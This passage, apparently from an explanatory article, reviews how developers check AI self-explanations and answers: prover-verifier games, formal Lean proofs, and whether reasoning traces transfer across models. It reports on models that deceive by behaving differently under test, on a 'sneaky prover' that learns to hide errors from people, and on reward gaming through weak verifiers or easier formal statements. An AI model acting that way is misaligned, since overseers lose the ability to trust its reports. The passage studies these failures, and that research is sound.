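The reward can't be more accurate than the measurements behind it. An automated procedure wrote the reference descriptions, and the trained explainer slightly outscored them on another measure. A model trained for longer on such descriptions could learn to repeat the procedure's mistakes. It could also answer the narrow questions it had practised while leaving out influences nobody had measured. Li and colleagues recommend checking self-reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that understands itself better might become better at deceiving people,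 for example by behaving differently when it recognizes a test.

Fine-tuning changed only the explainer, which is a copy of the original model. The explainer describes the original model rather than itself, so a developer who released the copy would have to measure the copy's computation again.

### Steps that a checker can verify

Developers who want to know whether an answer is right can reward solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. The helpful prover received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, while the sneaky prover received it for incorrect solutions that convinced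 the verifier.

Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a model had judged solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game had also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes from people.

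A model can game this reward only with an error that the verifier misses. Training the verifier against a sneaky prover helps only with the tricks that prover finds. The trained judges of human-likeness in *Echo-N1* failed in much the same way when the chatbot found new tricks. The verifier also has to learn from problems with known answers, and these are hardest to get where people most need help checking answers.

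A formal proof system removes much of this weakness. For example, people can write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a confident tone has no effect. Google DeepMind used the results of these checks as a training signal for AlphaProof, a system it announced in 2024.

The weak point is then the translation of the problem into formal language. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 by default. If a model had to prove that a customer who starts with 3 dollars and spends 5 is not in debt, it could use natural numbers and Lean would accept the proof, even though the customer owes 2 dollars. A model that writes its own translation may earn a reward for proving a statement that is easier than the original or means something else, so someone still has to check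 that the formal statement matches the question.

Even a perfect proof need not describe how the model found it. Consider the claim that 8,633 is not a prime number. The equation

$$89 \times 97 = 8{,}633$$

proves it, and anyone can check the multiplication. The solver might have tried the 24 prime numbers up to 89 in turn. It might have noticed that 8,633 is $93^2 - 4^2$, which gives the two factors at once, or it might have remembered them. All three solvers can submit the same proof, and the checker has no reason to treat them differently.

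A valid proof is often enough in mathematics, because a reader can accept the result without trusting the solver. It is less helpful for oversight. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't rule out that the program also sends the list to a stranger, unless the formal statement forbids that. The proof also doesn't explain why a model chose that program over another that would have worked.

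### Explanations that lead other models to the same answer

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to other models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took a reasoning trace from one model, had another model remove any statement of the answer, and used the result in place of a third model's own trace. They tested five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 medical calculations and 100 tasks that required inferring an instruction.

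Sharing a trace raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66% on the medical calculations, and from 54% to 62% on the instructions. Models also gave the same wrong answers more often. OpenThinker-7B answered 24% of the medical questions correctly with its own trace and 44% with one from gpt-oss-20b. OpenThinker's traces lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 43% to 26%, so the stronger model evidently followed much of the weaker model's reasoning, including its mistakes.

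These results show that a trace can influence whichever model receives it, but not that it describes how the original model reached its answer. The solver that recalled the answer to 17 × 24 and then wrote out a long multiplication didn't use those steps, but they would still lead any competent reader to 408. And a faithful account of an unusual method might fail to transfer because other models couldn't follow it.

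Shared habits could explain part of the agreement. At least three of the five models belong to or derive from the Qwen family, and all five learned from large amounts of human text. Pal and colleagues also built traces sentence by sentence, with several models proposing continuations and another choosing the one it could best predict. These traces produced the highest agreement, but the models were only about as accurate with them as with the better single-model traces. Choosing predictable sentences would probably help models agree whether or not those sentences recorded anyone's reasoning.

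Reinforcement learning can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues used it to train a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the medical questions. When other models used its traces, their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a second small model, based on Llama, both rose.

People seem to like transferable traces. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare gave higher ratings to the kinds of trace that produced more agreement between models, although the study compared only four kinds. If a developer used agreement as a cheaper substitute for human ratings, a model could earn the reward with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, as long as other models accepted it. A fairer test of faithfulness would include explanations that researchers already know to be false, such as Claude's account of how it added 36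 and 59. Another model that followed this account would carry the 1 and get 95, so the two would agree even though Claude did not add the numbers that way.
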